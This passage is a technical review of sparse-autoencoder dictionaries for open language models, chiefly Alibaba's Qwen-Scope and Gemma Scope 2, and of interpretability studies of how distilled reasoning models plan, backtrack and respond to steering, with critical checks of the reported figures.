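The groups that trained SAEs for Llama, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did not have those models' training data, so they used public web text, chats or reasoning problems. A developer can train its dictionaries on the model's own pretraining data, test them on unpublished checkpoints, and use them during further training. Alibaba's Qwen Team did all of this in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for its own models.

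### Seven models, 544 dictionaries

Qwen-Scope has two SAEs for the residual stream at every layer of seven models. The models have 272 layers in total, so there are 544 SAEs, which the Qwen Team counts as 14 groups.

| Model | Version | Layers | Activation length | Features (with L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Base | 28 | 2,048 | 32K (50 and 100) |
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 36 | 4,096 | 64K (50 and 100) |
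| Qwen3.5 2B | Base | 24 | 2,048 | 32K (50 and 100) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Base | 32 | 4,096 | 64K (50 and 100) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Instruct | 64 | 5,120 | 80K (50 and 100) |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Base, mixture-of-experts | 48 | 2,048 | 32K (50) and 128K (100) |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Base, mixture-of-experts | 40 | 2,048 | 32K (50) and 128K (100) |

The SAEs use the TopK rule. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the Qwen Team trained them on half a billion tokens from the models' own pretraining data. EleutherAI used 17 times as much text for Llama 3.1 8B, so any advantage of the Qwen SAEs comes from the match with the model's training data rather than the amount of text. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a second Alibaba group (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs for the instruct versions of three Qwen3 models on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection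 of educational web pages in English. A dictionary trained on that text has little chance of learning the classical Chinese feature that the Qwen Team uses in one of its steering examples.

The Qwen Team left out activations of extreme length, which occur mostly at the first token in the two Qwen3 dense models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an outside test of six of the SAEs, notes that the team does not give the cutoff. The team also publishes no reconstruction error or added loss for any of its SAEs. Anyone comparing them with Llama Scope has to measure both and choose a cutoff first.

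### Dictionaries for mixture-of-experts models

The "A3B" in Qwen3 30B-A3B means that about 3 billion of its parameters are active for each token. Its activations have a length of 2,048, the same as those of Qwen3 1.7B, although it has many more parameters in total. It probably packs more concepts into the same space, which is a good reason to give it a larger dictionary. The Qwen Team therefore trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 64 for both mixture-of-experts models. These wide SAEs have an L0 of 100 and the narrow ones have an L0 of 50, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of width from the effect of L0.

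Wide dictionaries take a lot of compute relative to a model of this kind. Finding the active features with the 128K dictionaries at all 48 layers takes 48 × 131,072 × 2,048, or about 13 billion, multiplications per token, roughly four times as many as running the model itself.

An SAE on the residual stream also cannot show which expert produced a feature, because the experts' outputs have already been added together. A researcher can record which experts the model used for each token and look for features that appear with them, but this shows only correlation. Transcoders trained on the expert layers might show more, but Qwen-Scope has none. Goodfire's SAEs for R1, which is also a mixture-of-experts model, have the same limit.

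### Which test questions are redundant?

Developers test each new checkpoint on many benchmarks, which takes a lot of computation. The Qwen Team wanted to know which benchmarks could be shortened without changing the ranking of the models, and whether they could use an SAE to find out without running a full evaluation.

To measure a benchmark's true redundancy, the team ranked 26 of its pretraining checkpoints, which differed in training length and data mixture, by accuracy on the whole benchmark and then on random subsets of the questions. Agreement between two rankings is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Redundancy is the average agreement over all subset sizes.

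The SAE version needs only one model. It records which features are active at the last token of each question. If F is the set of features that the whole benchmark activates, N the number of questions and cₙ the average share of F that n random questions activate, the redundancy score is

R̂ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / |F|

Suppose a benchmark has four questions that each activate 50 features. If all four activate the same 50, every cₙ is 1 and the score is 4/50 = 0.08. If they activate 200 different features, the cₙ are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the score is 2.5/200 = 0.0125.

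Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.85. Some of this may come from benchmark length, since both measures tend to rise with the number of questions. The sum in R̂ has more terms for a longer benchmark, while the number of features cannot exceed the size of the dictionary. The true redundancy tends to rise because a few hundred questions usually give a stable ranking, and most subsets of a long benchmark are larger than that. The Qwen Team gives counterexamples, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy, but does not report how well the number of questions alone would predict the ranking.

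The team also compared benchmarks with each other. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 per cent of the features that GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, activates. GSM8K activates only 10 per cent of the features that MATH activates. Together, these figures imply that MATH activates about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K. The team concludes that an evaluation that includes MATH can safely drop GSM8K. The evidence does not establish this, because MATH misses 37 per cent of GSM8K's features and the team did not test how dropping GSM8K affects the rankings.

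### Detecting toxic text

The Qwen Team used a public dataset of toxic and clean texts in 13 languages, with about 5,000 texts per language. For each feature, it calculated

Δ = P(active | toxic) − P(active | clean)

where a feature counts as active on a text if it is active on any token. The one to ten features with the highest Δ at a layer then form the detector, which flags a new text if any of them is active anywhere in it. There are no further weights to train.

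On 1,000 English texts the team had set aside, the best layers of Qwen3 1.7B and 8B reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that are flagged. Half of the test texts were toxic, so flagging everything would score 0.67. Toxic text is much rarer in most real uses. If precision and recall were both 0.9 on the balanced test, the detector would flag one in ten clean texts. On a forum where 1 per cent of posts are toxic, about 11 out of 12 flagged posts would then be clean.

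Features the team found with English texts worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. A tenth of the examples was enough to keep about 99 per cent of the performance. The team presents this as a reason to use SAE features instead of training a classifier, but it did not train a linear probe on the same examples for comparison.

### Writing safety examples for missing features

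Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, and rare kinds of harm may not appear in the examples. The Qwen Team looked for such gaps with the SAE for layer 30 of Qwen3 8B:

- A language model read the description of each feature and scored how relevant it was to safety.
- The team picked the relevant features that were not active on any of its existing examples.
- GPT-4 wrote new requests based on the descriptions of these features, including versions disguised as jailbreaks, and mostly GPT-3.5 wrote the responses.
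- The team kept a request only if it activated the intended feature.

The new examples covered 99.74 per cent of the target features, but the last step makes high coverage almost certain. The more important test is how a model behaves after training on the examples. The table shows the results in per cent.

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
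|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic for target features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Accuracy is 100 minus the average of two error rates, the share of harmless requests refused and the share of harmful requests that succeed. It was 6 points higher with the feature-driven examples than with 8,000 real examples. Fewer refusals of harmless requests added 7 points, and a slightly higher success rate for harmful requests took away 1.

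All the error rates are multiples of 0.5, which suggests the team used 200 requests of each kind. If so, the rise from 22 to 24 per cent is only four requests and could be chance, but the fall in refusals is probably too large to be chance.

Alibaba Cloud claims that the method makes training data about 15 times more efficient. This probably refers to the 8,000 examples that came close to the result of 120,000. But accuracy does not rise steadily with the number of real examples. It was 70.25 with 40,000, lower than with 8,000, so the ratio depends a lot on which rows one compares.

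### Stopping a model from slipping into Chinese

Multilingual models sometimes put a word of Chinese into an answer in another language. Before the release of Qwen-Scope, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied this with SAEs in *SASFT* and found features that are active almost only on text in one language. The Chinese feature grew stronger over the tokens just before a model switched to Chinese. Subtracting that feature's direction at the last layer made the switch less likely, while subtracting the English feature's had little effect. This is causal evidence that the Chinese feature contributes to the switch. The Qwen Team includes the Qwen3 results in its report.

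Subtracting the direction in every conversation would add work and could damage other abilities, so Deng and colleagues changed the training instead. While fine-tuning the model on example answers, they added a second term to the usual loss:

L = L(usual) + λ Σ ReLU(fₛ(x) − α)

Here fₛ(x) is the strength of a Chinese feature before the SAE sets weak or negative values to zero, and α is the feature's average strength in the language of the text. The sum covers the Chinese features, and the term applies only to text in other languages. It penalizes the model when a Chinese feature is stronger than its average for, say, Arabic text. Deng and colleagues did the same for Russian and Korean.

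They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers in the right language, and with a penalty on the probability of words from the wrong language. The table gives the percentage of answers with an unwanted language switch after training on the larger of two datasets. The reductions in brackets are calculated from these rates.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Word penalty | SAE loss |
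|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.66 (−19%) | 0.53 (−35%) | 0.22 (−73%) |
| 1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.11 (−42%) | 0.09 (−53%) | 0.03 (−84%) |
| 1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.34 (−6%) | 0.06 (−83%) | 0.00 (−100%) |
| 8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 (−27%) | 0.70 (−27%) | 0.66 (−31%) |
| 8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 (−44%) | 0.12 (−25%) | 0.07 (−56%) |
| 8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 (−49%) | 0.23 (−47%) | 0.07 (−84%) |

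Several of the Qwen Team's percentages for reinforcement learning on the 8B model do not match its own rates. For example, it lists the fall from 0.43 to 0.22 as 27 per cent, when it is about 49 per cent. With the correct figures, the SAE loss has a smaller lead on the 8B model than the report suggests. It prevents only 4 more unwanted switches into Chinese, the most common problem, per 10,000 answers than either alternative. On the smaller dataset, reinforcement learning did slightly better than the SAE loss for Russian (0.06 against 0.07).

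The SAE loss was clearly the best method for the 1.7B model and for Korean. Its effects on general ability were mixed. After training on the smaller Chinese dataset, the 8B model scored 2.1 points lower on MMLU and 2.4 points higher on a coding test than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Teaching a model not to repeat itself

Models occasionally repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. Reinforcement learning can hardly correct this, because it happens so rarely that the model almost never receives a penalty for it. The Qwen Team therefore used steering to make it happen more often.

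To find the features linked to repetition, the team took answers that had got stuck repeating themselves and compared each repeated token's activations at its first and last occurrence. Comparing the same token rules out differences that come from the word itself. Turning these features up made normal answers repetitive, and turning them down reduced repetition in answers prone to it. The features were also active when a user had asked the model to repeat a question. Deng and colleagues had suppressed the language features in training, but the team decided against doing the same with these because it might have damaged useful repetition.

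During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several normal answers to each training question plus one with the repetition features turned up. The low reward for that answer taught the model to avoid repetition. The team tested this on Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, the only one on which the team tested an application. In all three models, the share of repetitive answers to about 10,000 test prompts fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Other abilities changed unevenly. The 30B-A3B model's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but its score on an instruction-following test fell by 0.7 points.

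The experiment does not show that the SAE was necessary, because the team did not try producing repetitive answers with a short program that copies a paragraph many times. Steered answers may be better training material because they resemble the model's own failures, but only a comparison of the two could show that.

The team had first tried the opposite, steering the model towards better answers that it could learn from. This did not work because steering could not supply the exact steps of a solution and sometimes made the text less fluent.

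### What can outsiders repeat?

Alibaba has published the SAEs and the models but not the material behind every experiment.

| Result | What is public | What an outsider lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering examples | Models and SAEs | Nothing essential |
| Toxicity detector | Models, SAEs and dataset | Nothing essential |
| Less language switching | Models, training data and code | Nothing essential |
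| Safety examples | Models, SAEs and real examples | The synthetic examples |
| Less repetition | Models, SAEs and method | The fine-tuned starting models and training prompts |
| Benchmark redundancy | Models, SAEs and benchmarks | The 26 checkpoints |
| The SAEs themselves | The finished weights | The pretraining data |

The language-switching result is the easiest to check, and it doesn't depend on Alibaba's dictionaries. Deng and colleagues also ran the method on Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope and on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, and they report reductions in language switching on all five models.

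An outsider can calculate the feature score for benchmark redundancy but not the correlation of 0.85. They could test the idea on other models, such as the checkpoints of a fully open model like Apertus 1.5 or 26 downloadable models from different developers. Using models from different developers would be a harder test, because checkpoints from one developer differ partly in how long they trained. A longer-trained checkpoint tends to be better at everything, which makes the checkpoints easy to rank with few questions.

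Readers can browse the features of Qwen3.5 2B on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page, but in June 2026 they could not yet enter their own text there.

### Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind had already published dictionaries for two generations of its own models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the second suite, which came out in December 2025.

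| | Qwen-Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B |
| Mixture-of-experts models | Two | None |
| Places in each layer | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, and the MLP as a whole (transcoder) |
| Features | 32K to 128K | 16K and 256K at every layer, up to 1 million at four layers |
| L0 | 50 or 100 | 10 to 150 |
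| Text for base models | Qwen's pretraining data | Text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Instruct models | 27B only | All sizes |

Gemma Scope 2 is better suited than Qwen-Scope to tracing how a model builds up an answer over several layers, because it includes transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, all of which Qwen-Scope lacks. Its crosscoders learn one dictionary for four layers together, so a concept that persists through those layers can appear as one feature instead of four. Its cross-layer transcoders, provided for the 270M and 1B models, have features that can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own.

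McDougall and colleagues also trained copies of some dictionaries from different random starting points. Researchers can use these copies to check whether a feature appears every time or depends on chance, which the published Llama Scope dictionaries do not allow. An extra penalty on frequently active features removed all those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Such a penalty cannot be applied directly with the TopK rule, which Qwen-Scope uses.

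Google has not published Gemma's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot retrain the base-model dictionaries, just as they cannot retrain Qwen's. To make the instruct dictionaries, however, McDougall and colleagues started from the base dictionaries and continued training on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and answers written by Gemma. Anyone with the Gemma weights can generate similar text. The same approach would work for any downloadable instruct model, even if its developer publishes nothing about its data.

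### Who else publishes dictionaries?

Few developers publish SAEs for their own models. OpenAI published some for GPT-2 small, but outsiders trained the public SAEs for its newer gpt-oss-20b, as well as those for Llama and DeepSeek R1. Mistral and Moonshot AI do not appear to have published any. Google DeepMind may not keep publishing SAEs at the same pace, since its interpretability team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

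Developers' dictionaries can also fall behind their models. Qwen-Scope stops at Qwen3.5, and an individual made the dictionaries for the newer Qwen3.8 27B in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. They cover all 64 layers but have half as many features as the Qwen Team's dictionaries for Qwen3.5 27B. They were trained only on programming text, 110 million tokens per layer, because they are meant to help choose features for a small model that speeds up the large one.

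## What have studies of open reasoning models found?

Researchers who have a reasoning model's weights can study both its chain of thought and the activations behind each token, while users of closed reasoning models often see only a summary of the chain of thought. Researchers can often also compare an open reasoning model with its base model, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

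Most of the studies below use that model or similar distilled models built on Qwen, which are small enough to run on one graphics card. R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, unlike these distilled models.

### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences in a chain of thought that most influence the final answer. Forcing the model to answer after each sentence is an obvious way to measure this, but it can miss the effect of an early plan, which may only help after further work.

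Bogdan and colleagues instead cut the chain just before a sentence S and let the model continue from there 100 times. They do the same from just after S, then compare the two sets of final answers:

importance(S) = Σ p(a) · log[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when the model replaces S, and q(a) is the share when S stays. The result, called the KL divergence, is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical. Some replacements mean much the same as S, which makes the comparison uninformative, so the researchers count only replacements that a separate language model rates as sufficiently different in meaning.

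In one example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes up to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first leads toward 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer rises sharply.

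To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 80 per cent of continuations are right when sentence 13 stays. The model then writes 100 replacements for that sentence. Of these, 40 propose the same conversion, and 32 of their continuations are right. The other 60 try something else, and 18 of their continuations are right. Counting all 100 replacements, 50 per cent of continuations are right and the importance of sentence 13 is 0.22. Counting only the 60 that differ in meaning, 30 per cent are right and the importance is 0.58.

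The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition problems that the model solves between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. When influence was measured by resampling, sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks, had the most. Calculations had less, although they were the most common type of sentence. Calculations scored highest when the model was instead forced to answer partway through its reasoning. Resampling gave a similar pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

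Ten problems is a small sample, and the method works only on problems of medium difficulty, because no sentence can change the answer if the model always gets it right. The method also takes a lot of compute. An average chain had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so resampling at every sentence takes roughly 30 million tokens per chain.

Bogdan and colleagues also used the weights to look for a mechanism, and found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, typically plans, doubts and checks. Switching off 512 receiver heads, out of the model's 1,920 heads, reduced its accuracy from 64 per cent to 28 per cent, while switching off 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads, the difference was within the margin of error. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference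 is clear only when enough heads are switched off to severely impair the model in either case. A sentence's score from these heads also correlated only weakly (0.22) with its influence on later sentences in the resampling test.

### Steering a model to backtrack

If backtracking sentences matter, it is useful to know whether a researcher can control how often they occur. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, tested this on three distilled models, Llama 8B and Qwen 1.5B and 14B. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 500 chains of thought by type, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example. The researchers then calculated a direction for each type:

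v = (average activation on sentences of this type) − (average activation overall)

They included the token just before each labelled passage, because the model may decide to backtrack before it writes "Wait". They rescaled each v to the length of an average activation. To choose a layer, they used gradients to estimate how much adding v would change the model's next-token prediction, and ignored early layers where v mostly reflected particular tokens. They chose layer 12 of 32 for the Llama model and layer 29 of 48 for most behaviours in Qwen 14B.

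On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The directions for uncertainty and example testing worked in the same way. This is causal evidence that each direction influences its corresponding behaviour, but the test did not measure whether the answers improved. Venhoff and colleagues also limited each chain to 1,000 tokens, about a quarter of the average length in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, so the test provides little evidence about the later stages of long chains.

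### Features for "wait" and "perhaps"

Venhoff and colleagues had to name the behaviours in advance, which an SAE doesn't require. Two public sets of SAEs exist for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. One is the Fudan team's Llama Scope R1. For the other, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, described in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. The SAE's billion training tokens were half ordinary chats and half R1's reasoning on mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

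The quality of this SAE is uncertain. The preprint reports that it explains 68.5 per cent of the variance at an L0 of 86, while the conference version (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2 per cent at an L0 of 85 for what appears to be the same training set-up.

To find features related to reasoning, the researchers started with words. They compared R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that R1 uses much more often and that suggest doubt, reflection or exploration. They then scored each feature i:

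ReasonScoreᵢ = [μᵢ(R) / Σⱼ μⱼ(R)] · Hᵢ^0.7 − μᵢ(N) / Σⱼ μⱼ(N)

R is the set of tokens near one of the ten words, from two tokens before to three after, and N is all other tokens. μᵢ is the average strength of feature i on a set, and dividing it by the sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a feature tied to one word to 1 for an even spread. A feature that responds equally to five of the ten has an H of about 0.70, which multiplies the left-hand term by 0.78. A feature tied to one word has an H of 0, so it cannot score above zero.

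The researchers read the passages where each of the 200 features in the top 0.3 per cent was active, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered the model with one feature at a time, adding its direction at twice the feature's maximum strength. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average response length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

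| Feature turned up | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |

According to the abstract, steering improves results on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2 per cent while making the chains of thought 20.5 per cent longer. On MATH-500, these figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised the score by 2.2 points with responses only 5 per cent longer, while steering feature 16778 made responses 20.5 per cent longer and raised the score by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had the best result on AIME, with slightly shorter responses. The table therefore does not show that these features help by making the model think for longer.

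The gains are uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. Galichin and colleagues also used MATH-500 to select features from the 46 for further testing, which biases the later MATH-500 results upwards. In that selection round, nine features improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little and eight reduced it by up to 4 points.

### Reasoning, or words that go with it?

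A feature selected for its activity near "wait" may simply represent the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on several models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Galichin and colleagues' SAE. They tested the 100 features that differed most between chains of thought and ordinary web text, so their results may not apply to the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected from the same SAE.

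They inserted a few of the words or short phrases most associated with each feature into web text that contained no reasoning, and measured how much more active the feature became. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidate features responded. For the distilled Llama, 77 per cent responded with one dataset and 59 per cent with the other. Counting only large effects, the Llama figures fall to 46 and 25 per cent.

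For features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detects. As counterexamples, it then tried to write text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 features tested this way passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

The researchers offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation during reasoning has a fixed component, such as the word "wait", with strength 1. It also has a component that depends on how the model phrases its reasoning, with a total strength of about 1 spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. An SAE with a penalty on feature strengths shrinks every value and sets the small ones to zero. With perfectly matched features and a penalty coefficient of 0.4, it reduces each value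 by 0.2, so the fixed component keeps a strength of 0.8 while about 95 of the 100 small values are set to zero. Real SAE training is more complicated, and the researchers present this only as motivation for their tests.

The test for a reasoning feature is also very strict. A feature must be active for any wording of the same reasoning, so a feature for expressed doubt would fail if a paraphrase removed the doubt. Even a feature for the word "wait" could matter, since a model that writes "wait" may go on to check its work. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features. Their evidence shows that activity on reasoning text is a poor basis for calling a single feature a reasoning feature, but it does not show that these models lack internal representations of reasoning.

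Their steering test adds little. They describe the effects of steering three features in Gemma 3 12B as minimal changes or degradations, but one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. They did not compare these features with random directions, so this large drop could have occurred because the steering was too strong.

### Switching on step-by-step answers

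In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature can cause a model to reason. They prompted models either to answer directly or to think step by step on 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and found the features whose strength at the start of the response differed most between the two prompts. They tried these features one by one and kept those that improved the answers. They then gave the models new questions with the direct prompt and turned up the chosen features at the first generated token only.

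They used Goodfire's SAEs for Llama and Google DeepMind's for Gemma 3, and trained their own for Qwen3. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
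| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

These effects are much larger than those Galichin and colleagues found, but the starting point is different. Qwen3 0.6B wrote an average of only 14 tokens in response to the direct prompt, too few to work anything out, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B was already writing thousands. The steered Llama models also wrote much less than they did with the step-by-step prompt. The 70B model, for example, used 53 tokens instead of 268.

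Steering the same features helped less on other tasks. On a logic puzzle about the order of three objects, steering raised Qwen3 0.6B from 39.6 to 66.4 per cent, while the step-by-step prompt reached 82.8. On GPQA, steering helped little or not at all, and it lowered some models' scores. These results are hard to interpret because most models scored below 25 per cent with the step-by-step prompt, worse than guessing among four options. Qwen3's responses to that prompt averaged about 510 tokens and hardly varied in length, so the experiment probably cut most of them off before the answer.

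He and colleagues conclude that prompting for step-by-step reasoning activates particular internal features. They also report that suppressing these features harms performance even with a step-by-step prompt, and that the features do not depend on specific wording. The main experiment supports a narrower claim, that a feature can make the model start writing out steps. After the first few words, the model's own text can keep it going without further steering. The feature may therefore represent something like "explain before answering", and the ability to carry out the steps may come from other parts of the model.

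This result is compatible with that of Ma and colleagues, because a feature can trigger a behaviour without being a reliable sign of it. Ma and colleagues tested whether features respond to reasoning however it is worded, and the features that He and colleagues used did not have to pass that test.

### Is backtracking already present in base Llama?

Galichin and colleagues report that their reasoning features appear only in models trained to reason. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found evidence that part of the mechanism for backtracking is already present in the base model. They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write chains of thought for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences. They then ran these texts through both the distilled model and base Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated a backtracking direction from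 each model's activations at layer 10. The best results came from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

The base model's direction and the distilled model's direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above chance. Adding either direction to the distilled model made it backtrack by about the same amount, but neither made the base model backtrack.

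Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something, such as perhaps the uncertainty in a passage, that the distilled model learned to use as a signal to backtrack. The signal is probably not the word "Wait", since the direction from the base model did not directly raise the scores of such words. The direction was also an unreliable sign of backtracking, because it was present at many tokens where the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent where it did. The researchers suspect that several such signals work together.

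Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which weakens the result in two ways. Without steering, 63 per cent of the sentences this flagged were backtracking according to GPT-4o's labels, but at the two highest strengths they checked, only 48 per cent were. Some of the apparent increase may therefore be extra "waits" without real backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83 per cent of flagged sentences to be real backtracking, though, so errors in GPT-4o's labels may partly explain the lower figures. The measure would also miss backtracking that a base model expressed in other words.

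Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the backtracking direction did. This fits Goodfire's suspicion that R1 corrects course when steering disturbs it. Part of the backtracking direction's effect may be a general reaction to disturbance, which a base model has not learned.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Ward and colleagues studied one behaviour in one pair of models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. They trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. The SAE sorts sentences into broad types of reasoning step. They then trained one steering direction for each type, so that adding it to the base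 model's activations would make the base model's next token match the reasoning model's.

The resulting hybrid writes its answer as follows:

- Both models predict the next token.
- If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
- If they disagree, the small SAE uses the reasoning model's activation to decide which type of step is due.
- The hybrid adds the direction for that type to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

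Its score is the share of the gap in accuracy that it closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The best-controlled comparison uses three reasoning models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, with different training. Accuracy figures are percentages on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery, MATH-500 | Recovery, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
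| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 29% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 94% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the four models trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 76 per cent. The four distilled pairs averaged 8.5 per cent. The abstract gives 11 per cent for distilled models, but that average includes QwQ. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills its base already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

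Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs showed that the choice of direction and the timing both matter. The full method recovered about 77 per cent on these pairs. Steering with a randomly chosen type of step recovered 20 to 28 per cent, and replacing the trained directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28 per cent with the 32B model and made the 1.5B model worse.

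The hybrid still has to run the reasoning model alongside the base model at every token. A disagreement between them is a sign that a stronger model would do something else at that point, which is valuable on a problem the base model would get wrong. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out many of the steps when a better model indicates when and how to intervene, but not that the base model could easily learn the timing.

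The low scores for distilled models don't necessarily mean that these models learned new skills. R1-Distill-32B disagreed with its base often enough that the hybrid steered 23 per cent of tokens, compared with about 12 per cent for Open-Reasoner-Zero. A model that imitates R1's text picks up its style as well as its methods, and a dozen directions may be too few to reproduce both. Venhoff and colleagues also say the low recovery may come from limits in how they trained the directions.

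The Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied is one of the four distilled pairs, and the hybrid closed essentially none of its gap, with recoveries of −3, 1 and −6 per cent. This is consistent with their result, because base Llama can represent a signal that precedes backtracking without backtracking in response to it, which is also what they saw when they steered it. On this reading, distillation taught Llama to backtrack in response to a signal that the base model already represented.

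### Do the results carry over to R1 itself?

Neither group of models in the hybrid experiment closely matches R1, which DeepSeek trained with both large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised learning on examples. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone. QwQ, which was also trained with both methods, behaved like the distilled models. Combining the two methods may therefore be enough to change the result, but one model is weak evidence.

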